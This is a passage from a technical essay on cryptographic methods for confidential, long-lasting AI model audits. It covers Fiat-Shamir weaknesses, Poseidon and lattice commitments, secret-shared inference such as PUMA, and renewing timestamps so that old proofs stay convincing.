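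A false sumcheck claim passes only if the random challenge is one of a few points. With Fiat-Shamir, that challenge is a hash, which a sufficiently complex computation can calculate. Three researchers constructed a computation that predicts the challenge and makes the false claim correct at that point, so the proof passes even though the stated output is wrong. Switching to another hash function does not solve the problem in general, because a dishonest developer can write a new computation that includes the new hash.

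In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier calls the situations in which the attack works "still highly contrived" and does not expect practical attacks. That is reassuring when an honest party chooses the computation, but in an audit the developer usually supplies it and may have a reason to contrive one. The auditor should therefore insist on a standard architecture and ask about any part that has no obvious purpose in a neural network. Using a hash function too complicated for a network of the audited model's depth to compute gives further protection. The problem also affects GKR provers that use elliptic curves, so it is no reason to prefer them.

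### Is Poseidon safe enough?

SHA-256 works on individual bits, which are awkward to describe with additions and multiplications modulo a prime. This matters in recursion, where a developer proves that they have checked another proof, including all its hashes. Recursion can keep long computations manageable. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that Kaizen, a system for proving how a network was trained, uses recursion to produce 1.63-megabyte proofs that take a constant amount of work to check.

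Poseidon and its successor Poseidon2 are hash functions designed for proof systems. Each round adds constants to a list of numbers, raises some of the numbers to a small power such as the fifth, and multiplies the list by a fixed matrix. Proving one Poseidon hash takes roughly a hundredth as many multiplications as proving one SHA-256 hash.

The same simplicity helps attackers, who can write the whole function as polynomial equations and try to solve them. The defence is to use enough rounds, since each round raises the degree of the equations. After 64 rounds of fifth powers, about the number used for a 255-bit field, the degree reaches 5⁶⁴, or about 2¹⁴⁹. Attackers have found ways to skip some rounds and to solve the remaining equations faster. By 2025 they had won prizes for breaking versions with fewer rounds, but they had not broken the full function. The Ethereum Foundation is funding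 a $1 million effort to study the function's security, according to the newsletter Rosa Del Mar (2026).

Poseidon is a riskier choice than SHA-256 for a record that must last decades, because it dates from 2019 and has a much more regular structure, while SHA-256 has withstood public attacks since 2001. Some systems depend on Poseidon completely. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes a prover in which one Poseidon2 function hashes the data, builds the tree and generates the challenges, so a single weakness could affect all three.

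A developer who doesn't need recursion can build the tree with SHA-256 or BLAKE3 instead. One who does can compromise by publishing a second commitment to the weights that uses SHA-256. The auditor would then also need a proof that both commitments are to the same weights. Producing it means proving the SHA-256 hash of the whole model once, which is slow.

### Proofs from lattices

Lattice-based proofs replace the Merkle tree with an Ajtai commitment. The developer writes the weights as a list s of small numbers and publishes

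C = As mod q

where A is a public random matrix with far fewer rows than columns. If the developer could open C to another list s′ of small numbers, then A(s − s′) would be zero. Finding such a short, nonzero list is the short integer solution problem, or SIS. In Module-SIS, which *Lattice-based extended withdrawability* (2026) defines formally, the entries are polynomials instead of numbers.

For a toy example modulo 101, let A = (3, 7, 12) and s = (1, 2, 0), so C = 3 + 14 = 17. The list (4, 0, −1) gives 12 − 12 = 0, so adding it to s gives (5, 2, −1), which has the same commitment, 15 + 14 − 12 = 17. In real systems, A has so many rows that nobody knows how to find a short enough list. The numbers in the list have to be small because ordinary elimination would otherwise solve the equations.

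Adding two Ajtai commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, much as with Pedersen commitments. A developer can use this to merge many claims into one and get shorter proofs than a Merkle tree allows. LaBRADOR, from 2023, repeatedly replaces a long list with a shorter one and proves that each replacement was correct. Its proofs grow only polylogarithmically with the size of the statement. However, *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) reports that the error bound worsens with each level, so designers have to choose parameters for the full depth.

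LaBRADOR's verifier still does work proportional to the size of the statement. Greyhound, from 2024, reduces this to roughly the square root of that size, and it has no secret setup, as Wong and Raikos (2025) explain in *Lattice SNARKs*. Rameshan and Messmer (2026) also address slow verification, which they describe as the main shortcoming of earlier lattice proofs. Newer schemes such as LatticeFold+ and ProtogaLattice merge several proofs into one. Lattice commitments are also used in AI safety research. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses Module-SIS in a protocol that lets a weaker verifier check the work of a more powerful AI system.

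Lattice-based proof systems, like CKKS, use structured lattices for speed, and a quantum algorithm that finds short vectors in such lattices could break both the proofs and CKKS. For proofs, a break would mainly allow new forgeries and false openings, and would not undo earlier checks. Designers can raise the module rank, which slows Anthropic's 2026 algorithm. *Northstar* uses a rank of 4 with polynomials of degree 1,024.

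Some lattice commitments, including the BDLOP type in *Northstar*, are an exception because they are at least as long as the data and hide it behind a Module-LWE mask. Anyone who later solves Module-LWE can remove the mask and read the data, just as with a ciphertext, so a developer should not publish the weights in such a commitment. A short Ajtai commitment is much safer because a few kilobytes cannot contain a whole model. With enough added randomness, it hides the weights even from an attacker with unlimited computing power.

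### Broken proofs with intact assumptions

Flaws in the proof system are a more immediate danger than an attack on Module-SIS. Olejnik and Naskrecki found failures in lattice-based schemes, and *TAPAS* (2026) describes another in LZKSA, a scheme for combining machine learning updates when the data is spread over many users.

In a typical lattice proof, the developer hides the secret s by sending z = r + cs, where r is a random mask and c is the verifier's challenge. With elliptic curves, r can be any number modulo a large prime, so z reveals nothing about s. In a lattice proof, z has to stay small, so r must too. If r is between −100 and 100 and cs is 7, then z is between −93 and 107. A value of 105 reveals that cs is at least 5, and the average over many proofs reveals more. The standard remedy is rejection sampling, in which the developer discards some values of z so that the rest have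 the same distribution whatever the secret is.

LZKSA left this step out. It also ran the protocol only once, which gave a cheater a realistic chance of guessing the challenge. The protocol has to be repeated because there are few possible challenges. For an audit record, the leak from the missing step is worse than the unsoundness from the single run, because the developer cannot take back information from a proof that others have copied.

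### What does it cost to leave pairings?

Pairing-based proofs are by far the shortest. A Groth16 proof on BLS12-381 is 192 bytes. The size of an FRI proof depends on the number of queries. With 2²⁸ coefficients at rate 1/2, each query needs Merkle paths of 28, 27, 26 and so on down to one hash, for a total of 406 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash and 256 queries, the proof is 3.3 megabytes.

| Commitment or proof | Size | Work to check |
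|---|---|---|
| Groth16, any computation | 192 bytes | A few pairings |
| FRI, 2²⁸ coefficients, proven parameters | About 3.3 MB | About 104,000 hashes |
| Greyhound, 2³⁰ coefficients | 53 kB | Grows with the square root of the size |

A lower rate makes FRI proofs shorter. At rate 1/16, the Johnson bound allows two bits of security per query, so 64 queries are enough and the proof shrinks to about one megabyte. But the developer has to compute and hash a table eight times as long.

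Storing data on a blockchain is expensive, and the Ethereum Foundation wants proofs below 300 kilobytes, according to Brave New Coin's *ethereum shifts focus from speed to security with new 2026 deadline*. An audit archive has no such limit. The curve-based proofs of Liang and colleagues already take up 17 to 20 megabytes, so a few megabytes of hashes would hardly matter.

Proving time is a bigger concern. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement in which a hash-based system took 463 seconds on a server CPU to commit to one polynomial with 2²⁸ coefficients and prove one of its values. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 27 such polynomials, which would take about three and a half hours. That is acceptable for something the developer does once per model, and a GPU should be faster. Hash-based systems can also use numbers of 31 to 64 bits, which are faster to multiply than the 256-bit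 numbers that elliptic curves require.

Few machine-learning provers use hashes for anything beyond committing to the model's weights. One that does is DeepProve, whose open-source code combines sumchecks with Basefold, a Merkle-based commitment. Xia and colleagues list its speed on CPU servers as up to 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and its verification time as 1 to 3.7 seconds per proof. The curve-based zkLLM takes a similar time per token for a model about a hundred times as large, but it runs on a GPU and proves a single pass through the text. Benno and colleagues note that DeepProve's public code lacks the lookup arguments that some operations need.

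Developers might not have to rewrite a whole prover, because the sumcheck part is largely independent of the commitment. In principle, a system such as zkLLM could keep its method for matrix products and replace its curve-based commitments with Merkle trees or Greyhound. The new version would need its own security analysis, since curve-based designs often add commitments together, which is not possible with Merkle trees.

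Hash-based proofs could also make tests on encrypted weights safer. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (2026) uses Basefold to prove that someone performed a computation on CKKS ciphertexts correctly. A developer could demand such a proof before decrypting a result, so that a dishonest auditor could not get the weights decrypted by submitting them in place of a result.

Moving from pairing-based to hash-based proofs usually weakens zero knowledge. Groth16, which uses pairings, has perfect zero knowledge, but a hash-based proof usually hides the unopened values behind salted hashes, which protect them only against attackers with limited computing power. *Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* proves secrecy for an idealised version of its protocol and notes that the actual proof still needs an argument against quantum attackers.

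A developer can also lose the benefit of a hash-based proof by replacing it with a shorter one at the last step. To save space on a blockchain, many systems use Groth16 to prove that the hash-based proof passes the check, then publish only the Groth16 proof. Google's evidence for its secret quantum circuits takes this form. Anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can forge the Groth16 proof without breaking the hash function, so an auditor should ask for the original, longer proof and archive it.

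## Can weights be kept secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power?

An attacker with unlimited computing power could decrypt the CKKS ciphertexts in the auditor's archive by trying every possible secret key. The attacker would recognise the right key because only that key leaves small errors in all the equations. Switching to hash-based proofs or using larger parameters does not prevent this. To keep weights secret from such an attacker, a developer has to make sure that no single outsider ever holds enough information to determine them.

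### Everlasting security

Statistical security is impossible for many tasks, so cryptographers also study a weaker guarantee. In *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation*, Unruh calls a protocol everlastingly secure if it withstands attackers who have limited computing power while it runs and unlimited power afterwards. The hardness assumption then has to hold only while the protocol runs, which is much easier to judge than whether it will withstand the attacks of 2050.

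A Pedersen commitment is perfectly hiding, so it reveals nothing about the weights even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. A developer who learns to compute discrete logarithms only after the protocol has ended cannot use that ability to cheat in it.

Unruh notes that public-key encryption can never be everlastingly secure, and that symmetric encryption needs a key as long as the message to be so. AES-256, a standard cipher with 256-bit keys, is therefore not everlastingly secure. A model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each is a file of 112 billion bits. Its AES ciphertext decrypts to at most 2²⁵⁶ different files, one per key, and almost certainly only one of them is a working model. A one-time pad, which adds a fresh random bit to every bit of the file, leaves every file of that length equally possible.

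### Hide forever or bind forever?

No commitment can be both statistically hiding and statistically binding. Suppose a developer commits to a weight file W by publishing C. An attacker with unlimited computing power can list every file that could have produced C. If W is the only one, the attacker has found the weights. If the list contains other files, a developer with the same power can open C to any of them.

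Allowing small errors does not help. Let δ be the probability that a commitment to another file W′ also has an opening to W, and let ε be an attacker's best advantage in telling commitments to the two files apart. The attacker can test whether C has an opening to W. Commitments to W always pass, and commitments to W′ pass with probability δ, so

ε + δ ≥ 1

Statistical hiding needs a tiny ε and statistical binding needs a tiny δ, so a designer has to choose.

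Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) argue in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function* that a commitment's hiding property should last forever. Their reason is that binding typically protects only openings that happen while the protocol runs, whereas unopened commitments have to stay secret long afterwards.

This argument does not quite apply to audits, because a court may order the developer to open the commitment ten years later. By then the weights may be worthless or public, but it will still matter which model the auditor tested, so a commitment that binds forever would serve the court better.

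For weights, a commitment that hides forever is still a better choice than one that binds forever. A statistically binding commitment to the 7-billion-parameter model would be about 14 gigabytes and, like the CKKS ciphertext, would expose the whole model to anyone who later broke its hiding. The developer and the auditor can still protect a record if its binding is about to fail, but they cannot make leaked weights secret again.

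A commitment that is permanently binding, but secret only from attackers with limited computing power, can suit an auditor who commits to test questions before the audit and plans to publish them afterwards. The questions take up little space and need to stay secret only briefly, and permanent binding would show that the auditor never changed them.

Haitner and colleagues point out that a developer who wants permanent hiding can use collision-resistant hash functions for binding instead of elliptic curves. In one construction, the developer hashes the weights to a 256-bit value d, picks a random 1,024-bit string r and publishes the 256-bit hash of r. About 2⁷⁶⁸ values of r match that hash. The developer also publishes a randomly chosen linear function L and the sum L(r) + d. Since L(r) is almost perfectly random to anyone who does not know r, it hides d like a one-time pad. To open the commitment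 to different weights, the developer would have to find a hash collision.

### Computing on shares

A commitment fixes the weights, but a confidential test also requires someone to run the model, and two parties generally cannot do this with everlasting security on their own. Unruh shows that they cannot achieve everlasting security even for oblivious transfer, a basic task in which a recipient gets one of two messages and the sender doesn't learn which. Combining an everlastingly secure commitment with a quantum protocol that would be secure given an ideal commitment does not solve the problem either. An auditor therefore has to examine the secrecy of the whole protocol, not just of its parts.

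Weights can be kept secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power if more parties take part. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a general protocol by Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson that is secure against such an attacker, as long as only a limited number of parties collude and every pair has a secure channel.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PUMA*, use three parties and assume that no two of them collude. The following example works modulo 10, so only the last digit of each number counts. The developer's weight is 3 and the auditor's input is 2:

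1. The developer picks three random digits that add up to 3, such as 4, 8 and 1. Party A gets 4 and 8, party B gets 8 and 1, and party C gets 1 and 4.
2. The auditor splits the input into 9, 6 and 7, which add up to 22, or 2. A gets 9 and 6, B gets 6 and 7, and C gets 7 and 9.
3. Multiplying the two sums gives nine small products, and each party can compute three of them. A computes 4·9 + 8·9 + 4·6 = 132, or 2. B computes 8·6 + 1·6 + 8·7 = 110, or 0. C computes 1·7 + 4·7 + 1·9 = 44, or 4.
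4. The results add up to 2 + 0 + 4 = 6, which is 3 × 2.

Party A knows that the weight is 4 + 8 plus a digit it hasn't seen. That digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, and so is the weight. More computing power doesn't help A, because it has no equation to solve. But any two parties together hold all three digits.

Before the next multiplication, the parties must pass on their results so that each holds two shares again. If B sent its 0 to A unchanged, A would learn an equation relating the two digits it lacks. The parties therefore first add random masks that sum to zero modulo 10, such as 5, 9 and 6. The shares become 7, 9 and 0, which still add up to 6 modulo 10.

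Dong and colleagues generate these masks from short seeds with a pseudorandom generator, so they prove only computational security. An attacker with unlimited power who later obtained one party's complete records could search for the missing seed. For statistical security, the parties would have to exchange truly random masks, which would roughly double the traffic for multiplications. The other steps, such as comparisons, would also need truly random numbers.

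### How fast is inference on shares?

PUMA ran LLaMA-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, on three 128-core servers. Producing one token from an eight-token prompt took about 200 seconds and required the servers to exchange 1.8 gigabytes. The shared model behaved almost exactly like the original. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 14.53 on 50 samples, compared with 14.59 for the original. PUMA does not hide the architecture, and no form of sharing hides what the model's answers reveal about its weights.

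Each additional prompt token added about 20 seconds. If that rate continued, a 128-token question would take about 43 minutes, and a thousand such questions would take a month on one set of servers. An auditor could rent several sets and divide the questions among them. Each party stores two 64-bit shares per weight, or about 112 gigabytes, far less than the 6.1 terabytes needed for the model encrypted with CKKS.

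*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) surveys 62 systems based on secret sharing, homomorphic encryption or both. The largest conventional model in these systems has remained at 13 billion parameters since 2024. Using PUMA's figures, the paper projects that generating each token would take about 27 minutes for a 70-billion-parameter model and 2.6 hours for a 405-billion-parameter model, excluding the time to process the prompt.

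| System | Parties | Model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | Three | LLaMA-7B, 8-token prompt | 200 seconds for one token |
| SIGMA | Two, plus a dealer of keys | 7 to 13 billion parameters | 23 to 38 seconds per pass, after preparing 255 to 419 GB of keys |
| FuseFSS | Two, with keys prepared in advance | BERT-large, 128 tokens | 3 seconds, after preparing 37 GB of keys |

The SIGMA figures come from Das and colleagues, and the FuseFSS figures from *FuseFSS* (2026). These two systems are faster because they use function secret sharing, in which each server gets a key that lets it evaluate its part of a comparison or similar step. The keys hide the masks on intermediate results, but only from an attacker with limited computing power. Someone who broke the pseudorandom generator behind the keys could remove the masks and might then work out the weights. An audit that needs everlasting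 secrecy would have to do without this speed-up.

Network speed matters as much as processor speed. *Comet* (2025) reports that two models of about 7 billion parameters needed over an hour to generate 16 tokens from a 512-token prompt, and that communication took more than 90 percent of that time.

Most systems also assume that every party follows the protocol. Das and colleagues count 55 such systems and only four that account for cheating. In an audit, a cheating party could falsify the score. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) protect against this in *Mosformer*, a three-party system they tested on BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than current language models.

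### Collusion, now or later

If two of PUMA's three parties pool their shares in 2040, they can read the weights by adding them together, without a quantum computer or a new attack. Dong and colleagues suggest running the parties at different cloud companies and consider it reasonable to assume that large vendors won't collude. That assumption is plausible for a computation that takes an afternoon, but less so over decades in which companies merge, change owners and get hacked.

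With more parties, more of them would have to collude. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) describes tests with 11 to 63 parties. More parties usually mean much more communication, but in *SMASH*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a way to make communication grow only in proportion to the number of parties, even with protection against cheating.

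An audit can also use the fact that the developer already knows the weights and wants to protect them. The developer and the auditor can each hold one of two random numbers that add up to a weight. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SPRINT*, use shares of this kind between two servers. To multiply a weight w by an input x, the two sides need shares of random numbers a and b and of their product ab, which an independent dealer can supply. They reveal only w − a and x − b to each other and compute shares of

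wx = ab + (w − a)b + (x − b)a + (w − a)(x − b)

The auditor learns w − a but not a, so an auditor who keeps every message forever still learns nothing about w beyond what the test results reveal. The dealer could recover w by colluding with the auditor, or the test questions by colluding with the developer. The dealer should therefore delete the random numbers as soon as the audit ends. This arrangement seems to suit an audit best, because the weights stay safe if either the auditor or the dealer is honest.

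Capano and colleagues save time by sharing only the parameters that changed when the developer adapted a public model, which are about one percent of the total. This works for an audit only if the developer is willing to say which public model it used.

### Refreshing shares and protecting the links

An intruder might steal A's shares in 2027 and B's in 2030. Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, proposed renewing the shares at intervals without changing the secret. The parties could add random digits whose sum ends in zero, such as 3, 5 and 2, to the shares 4, 8 and 1, keeping only the last digit of each result. The new shares are 7, 3 and 3, and their sum still ends in 3. A's old 4 and 8 and B's new 3 and 3 belong to different sets of shares, so the intruder learns nothing about the secret by combining them.

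Refreshing works only if the parties delete their old shares. Two dishonest parties who kept their shares from 2026 can combine them at any time to recover the weights. If nobody plans to test the model again, the parties should delete all their shares after the audit. In the three-party scheme, the weights stay secret even if one party keeps its share.

If the developer sent the shares over ordinary encrypted connections, an attacker who recorded the traffic and later breaks the key exchange can read all the shares and add them up without any party's help. Renewals have the same weakness. *SAFE* (Buchmann, Dessouky and colleagues, 2020) describes share renewal as prohibitively expensive because every pair of parties needs a channel that is secure against unlimited computing power. The storage system *LINCOS* creates such channels with one-time pads and quantum key distribution, which uses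 quantum signals to agree on keys.

For a single audit, couriers could do the same job by delivering each party's 112 gigabytes on a disk, along with random keys for one-time pads. At PUMA's rate, a thousand 128-token questions would generate roughly 28 terabytes of traffic, so the keys would fit on a few large hard disks. The parties could also put their servers in one guarded building and connect them by cable, but someone who broke in could then reach all the shares.

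### An auditor who secretly keeps a copy

Simpler measures help against thieves, but most do little against a dishonest auditor:

| Measure | Thief who raids the archive later | Auditor who secretly kept a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the CKKS ciphertexts after the audit | Finds nothing | No effect |
| Wrapping stored ciphertexts in AES-256 | Has to break AES-256 as well as CKKS | No effect on a copy made while the ciphertexts were unwrapped |
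| Computing on the developer's premises | Finds nothing | Prevents the copy, if nobody can take data out |

AES-256 is a very strong second layer, even against quantum computers, though it is not everlastingly secure. It also makes deletion easier. If the developer holds the only AES key and destroys it after the audit, all the wrapped copies become unreadable, including backups the auditor has forgotten.

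Keeping the computation on the developer's premises is the only one of these measures that stops a dishonest auditor from getting any copy of the weights. The developer would have to disconnect the machines from outside networks and search visitors, because a reduced copy of the encrypted 7-billion-parameter model fits on a USB stick. The auditor needs assurance that the machine runs the agreed test, and secure hardware can provide some. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls such hardware the only pragmatic way to protect language-model inference at present. If the weights never leave the site, a flaw found in the chip years later won't expose them to the auditor.

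*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) analyses a compromise that splits the computation between a trusted machine and an untrusted one. In an audit, the developer could run the trusted part and give the auditor only the rest.

Copying ordinary data leaves no trace, so nobody can prove that they have deleted it. Proof of deletion is possible for quantum data because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) presents quantum protocols for commitments and joint computation that become everlastingly secure once a party has deleted its data. Applying them to the billions of bits in a language model's weights would take far more quantum memory than exists.

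## How can an old proof stay convincing after its assumption fails?

Once discrete logarithms are easy to compute, a forger can make a pairing-based proof in 2036, date it 2026 and add a forged ECDSA signature. The verification program accepts the proof because it only checks an equation that contains no date. The court's expert therefore needs evidence of the file's age that does not depend on elliptic curves.

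### Dating a file with hash functions

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, start from cause and effect. To show that a document existed before some moment, its owner has to cause an event that depends on the document and that other people can observe. To show that someone wrote it after some moment, the document has to contain something nobody could have predicted earlier. An audit needs both kinds of evidence, because the developer must commit to the weights before learning the questions. In the running example, the dates could be:

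1. On 2 March 2026, the developer sends the auditor the Pedersen commitment, and its hash goes into a public record.
2. On 9 March, the auditor uses that day's lottery numbers to select benchmark questions from a large pool fixed in advance. Nobody could have known the selection a week earlier.
3. On 12 March, the developer delivers the proof. The auditor checks it and puts a hash of the whole audit record into the public record.

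In 1991, Haber and Stornetta, in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, proposed a way to keep such a public record without having to trust the company that runs it. The company links all the hashes it receives into a chain. If h₅₀₀ is the hash of the auditor's file and L₄₉₉ is the previous link, the next link is

L₅₀₀ = H(L₄₉₉, h₅₀₀)

Every later link depends on h₅₀₀, so to insert a backdated file at position 500, the company would have to change all of them. Any customer who had kept one of the original links could then prove the fraud.

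Checking a long chain is slow, so Bayer and colleagues combine many hashes in a Merkle tree and publish only the root. They suggest publishing it in a daily newspaper advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. If customers submit a million files a day, each customer needs to keep only 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. In 2036, the expert hashes the audit record, combines the result with the 20 stored hashes and compares the root with the one in the newspaper of 13 March 2026. A forger would need a different file that leads to the same root, and finding one would take about 2¹²⁸ steps even on a quantum computer.

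The hash should also cover the verification program, the test questions and the proof system's public parameters. If the hash didn't cover the parameters, someone who could compute discrete logarithms in 2036 could choose new ones that made the genuine proof appear to support a different score.

### Public logs

A public log can serve the same purpose as the newspaper, but continuously. The best-known examples are the Certificate Transparency logs, which list the certificates that websites use to identify themselves. Each log's operator keeps all entries in a Merkle tree and regularly publishes the root. A few extra hashes prove that yesterday's tree is the beginning of today's, so the operator can't secretly remove or backdate entries. Anyone can also read the logs, and Hurst (2026) used them in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* to calculate that about 23 percent of unexpired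 web certificates depend on a certificate authority with a P-256 key.

Certificate Transparency logs accept only certificates, but a log for audit records could work the same way. The operator's signature would not be enough to authenticate an old root. If the operator signs with an elliptic-curve key, a forger who later breaks that key could sign a false root dated March 2026. An expert checking the log therefore has to compare the root with copies that other people saved at the time. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta likewise make security depend on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining available.

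### Renewing a timestamp

Many timestamping authorities sign a hash together with the time, and that signature can become forgeable too. Bayer and colleagues showed how to extend a timestamp's validity. Before the old method fails, the owner gets a new timestamp, made with a better method, on both the document and the old timestamp. The original date remains credible because the new timestamp shows that the old one existed when only the authority could have made it.

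Haber and Stornetta's first paper suggested renewing the old timestamp alone. This fails if the weakness is in the hash function, because the old timestamp contains only a hash of the document. Someone who can make two documents with the same hash under the old function could attach the renewed timestamp to either.

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, turned renewal into an internet standard, RFC 4998, for archives that may have to keep signed documents for 30 years or more. The standard has a quick procedure for weak signatures and a slower one for weak hash functions. The following timeline assumes, for illustration, that researchers find a weakness in SHA-256 in 2033:

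| Date | Reason | What the archive does |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2026 | The audit ends | Hashes each item with SHA-256, builds a tree and gets an ECDSA-signed timestamp T₁ on the root |
| January 2027 | ECDSA is in doubt | Hashes T₁ and gets a timestamp T₂ with a post-quantum signature |
| 2033 | SHA-256 is in doubt | Hashes every item again with a new function, together with T₁ and T₂, and gets a timestamp T₃ |

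The renewal in 2027 does not touch the audit record itself, so an archive can put millions of old timestamps into one tree and renew them all at once. In 2033, the archive has to read every item. For an item d, it uses the new hash function H to calculate

h′ = H(H(d), H(T₁, T₂))

and builds a new tree from these values. The Bouncy Castle software library supports both procedures, according to the documentation in Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*.

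The expert in 2036 checks the timestamps from newest to oldest. T₃ must be secure in 2036, T₂ must have been secure when the archive obtained T₃, and T₁ must have been secure when it obtained T₂. If all three checks succeed, the expert can accept the date of 12 March 2026, even though anyone can forge ECDSA signatures by then. The archive also has to keep the certificates and revocation lists needed for these checks, since the timestamping authority may no longer exist. If the archive had waited until after the break to renew T₁, T₂ would prove only that the file existed on the day of the renewal.

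Hashing each item separately lets the auditor delete the encrypted weights after the audit. Gondrom and colleagues point out that deleting one item from the hash tree does not affect the evidence for the others. The auditor keeps the deleted item's hash, but a thief could not recover the weights from it.

### Moving the weight commitment

Timestamps can preserve the commitment C, but they do not prove which weights it contains. Gondrom and colleagues warn that a timestamp on a ciphertext may not prove what the original text was, because someone might find another key that decrypts it to something else. Similarly, once the assumption behind a Pedersen commitment fails, the developer can open the commitment to different weights.

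The developer therefore has to move the weights to a new commitment while the old one is still binding:

1. The developer makes a hash-based commitment R to the same weights w₀, w₁, w₂, … and publishes it next to C.
2. A hash of C and R supplies a random number r, which the developer could not have known before fixing both commitments.
3. The developer proves that the sum w₀ + w₁r + w₂r² + … modulo p is the same for both commitments, without revealing the sum.
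4. The archive timestamps C, R and the proof before anyone can compute discrete logarithms.

If the weights in C and R differed, the two sums would be different polynomials in r. For a model with 7 billion weights, these polynomials can agree at no more than about 7 billion of the 2²⁵⁵ possible values of r. The chance that the sums match at a random r even though the weights differ is therefore at most about 2⁻²²². This method avoids the slow work of proving every hash in the tree, but R must be a commitment that supports these sums, such as the polynomial commitments behind hash-based proofs. The equality proof can still use elliptic curves if its timestamp shows that it predates the break.

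Even a perfect proof system won't help if the developer waits too long to replace the old commitment. In the earlier example, the developer committed to the weight 4 but could open C to 7 after computing the discrete logarithm. They could then make a new hash-based commitment to 7 and prove that both commitments can be opened to the same weight. The proof would pass because the statement is true, and nothing in C shows that the weight was 4 during the audit.

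A hash-based commitment may also need replacing. If SHA-256 weakens, the archive can rehash R but not the weights, which it doesn't have. Only the developer can make a new commitment and prove that it matches the old one, and by then the developer may be bankrupt or have deleted the model. Asking for both C and R during the audit takes a few more hours of computing but at least removes the need to move from elliptic curves later.

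### A new proof, or the auditor's word?

The court can sometimes do without the old proof. The developer can make a new proof of the 91 percent score with the methods of 2036 if it still has the weights, the original rounding rules and the test questions, and if a hash-based commitment from March 2026 still identifies the weights. The court could also ask new questions, such as how the model responds to the input that led to the harm. But a developer who expects an embarrassing result may say the weights are gone, and the European retention rules cover documentation rather than weights.

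The auditor could instead sign a statement on 12 March 2026 that the verification program accepted a file with a particular hash, and that the commitment arrived before the auditor chose the questions. The court can use the statement even if the developer has disappeared, but it has to trust the auditor. Checking a proof usually takes seconds at most, so several independent organisations could check it in 2026 and sign their own statements. The court would then need to trust only one of these organisations.

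| Evidence in 2036 | What it requires | Would it expose a score the developer forged in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Old proof with renewed timestamps | The complete file and an unbroken series of timestamps | No |
| Auditor's statement | An honest auditor, and timestamps for the signature | No, unless the auditor also tested the model some other way |
| New proof from the kept weights | The weights, and a hash-based commitment older than the questions | Yes |

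### What if someone keeps the break secret?

A timestamp proves that a file existed on a certain date. To trust a proof in that file, a court must also know that nobody could forge such proofs on that date, so a secret attack can defeat the audit record.

If the developer already had the attack in March 2026, the forged proof's timestamp and every later renewal would be genuine.

An attacker who found a way to forge ECDSA signatures in November 2026 could make a false timestamp dated 12 March. If the archive accepted it and renewed it with its other timestamps in January 2027, the forgery would have a valid post-quantum signature, and the expert in 2036 could not tell it from an honest record. Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two evidence records with different hash functions, from authorities that use different signature algorithms, in case a method fails before anyone announces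 it. A root printed in a newspaper in March would also expose the false timestamp. But neither precaution helps if the developer could forge the proof itself in March.

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported privately to the US government in 2026 make this a current problem. In a joint statement, the companies said that the discoveries came "in recent months" and that they are withholding the methods and exact discovery timelines. If the weaknesses turn out to affect pairing-based proofs, a court will need to know whether a proof from the summer of 2026 came before or after the discovery. Even if the companies publish the dates, someone else may have known about the weaknesses earlier.

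Andy Wang suspects that the NSA already knew of the attack, because in 2015 it told suppliers who had not yet moved from RSA to elliptic curves to avoid spending much on the move. He also argues that the NSA could hardly be confident that P-384 will survive if it learned of the attack only weeks ago. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin offers a simpler explanation for the 2015 advice in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). He suggests that the agency had begun to worry about quantum computers. Wang objects that quantum computers would break RSA too. But if both systems will have to be replaced, it makes sense to tell suppliers not to pay for two moves. The 2015 advice is therefore weak evidence of a secret attack, though a court could not rule one out.

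People who discover an attack could help future courts by timestamping a description of it that day and publishing the description once that is safe. The timestamp would prove that they knew of the attack by that date, but it could not prove that nobody knew before then, so new evidence can only make the date of the break earlier.

A second proof based on a different assumption gives better protection. Suppose a court thinks there was a 5 percent chance that the developer could secretly forge curve-based proofs in March 2026, and the same chance for hash-based proofs. If these chances were independent, the chance that the developer could forge both would be 0.25 percent. They are probably not fully independent, because an AI model good enough to find one attack is more likely to find the other.

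Chrome's planned ban on certificate authorities' P-256 keys shows that an old date counts for little once people distrust a signature method. According to Hurst, the ban applies regardless of when the authority issued the certificate, and it affects 340 authority certificates belonging to eight organisations. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) tells website owners to get replacement certificates, but an archive cannot later get a new timestamp dated March 2026.

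Courts will therefore need a less drastic rule. Their software should reject a timestamp signed only with ECDSA unless a stronger timestamp covered it before a chosen cutoff date. The rule has to apply to every record the court receives. If the software still accepts unrenewed timestamps, a forger can present one, even if honest archives have renewed theirs. Valsorda makes the same point about websites, which are secure only when their visitors' software no longer trusts any vulnerable key.

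### Which migration dates matter?

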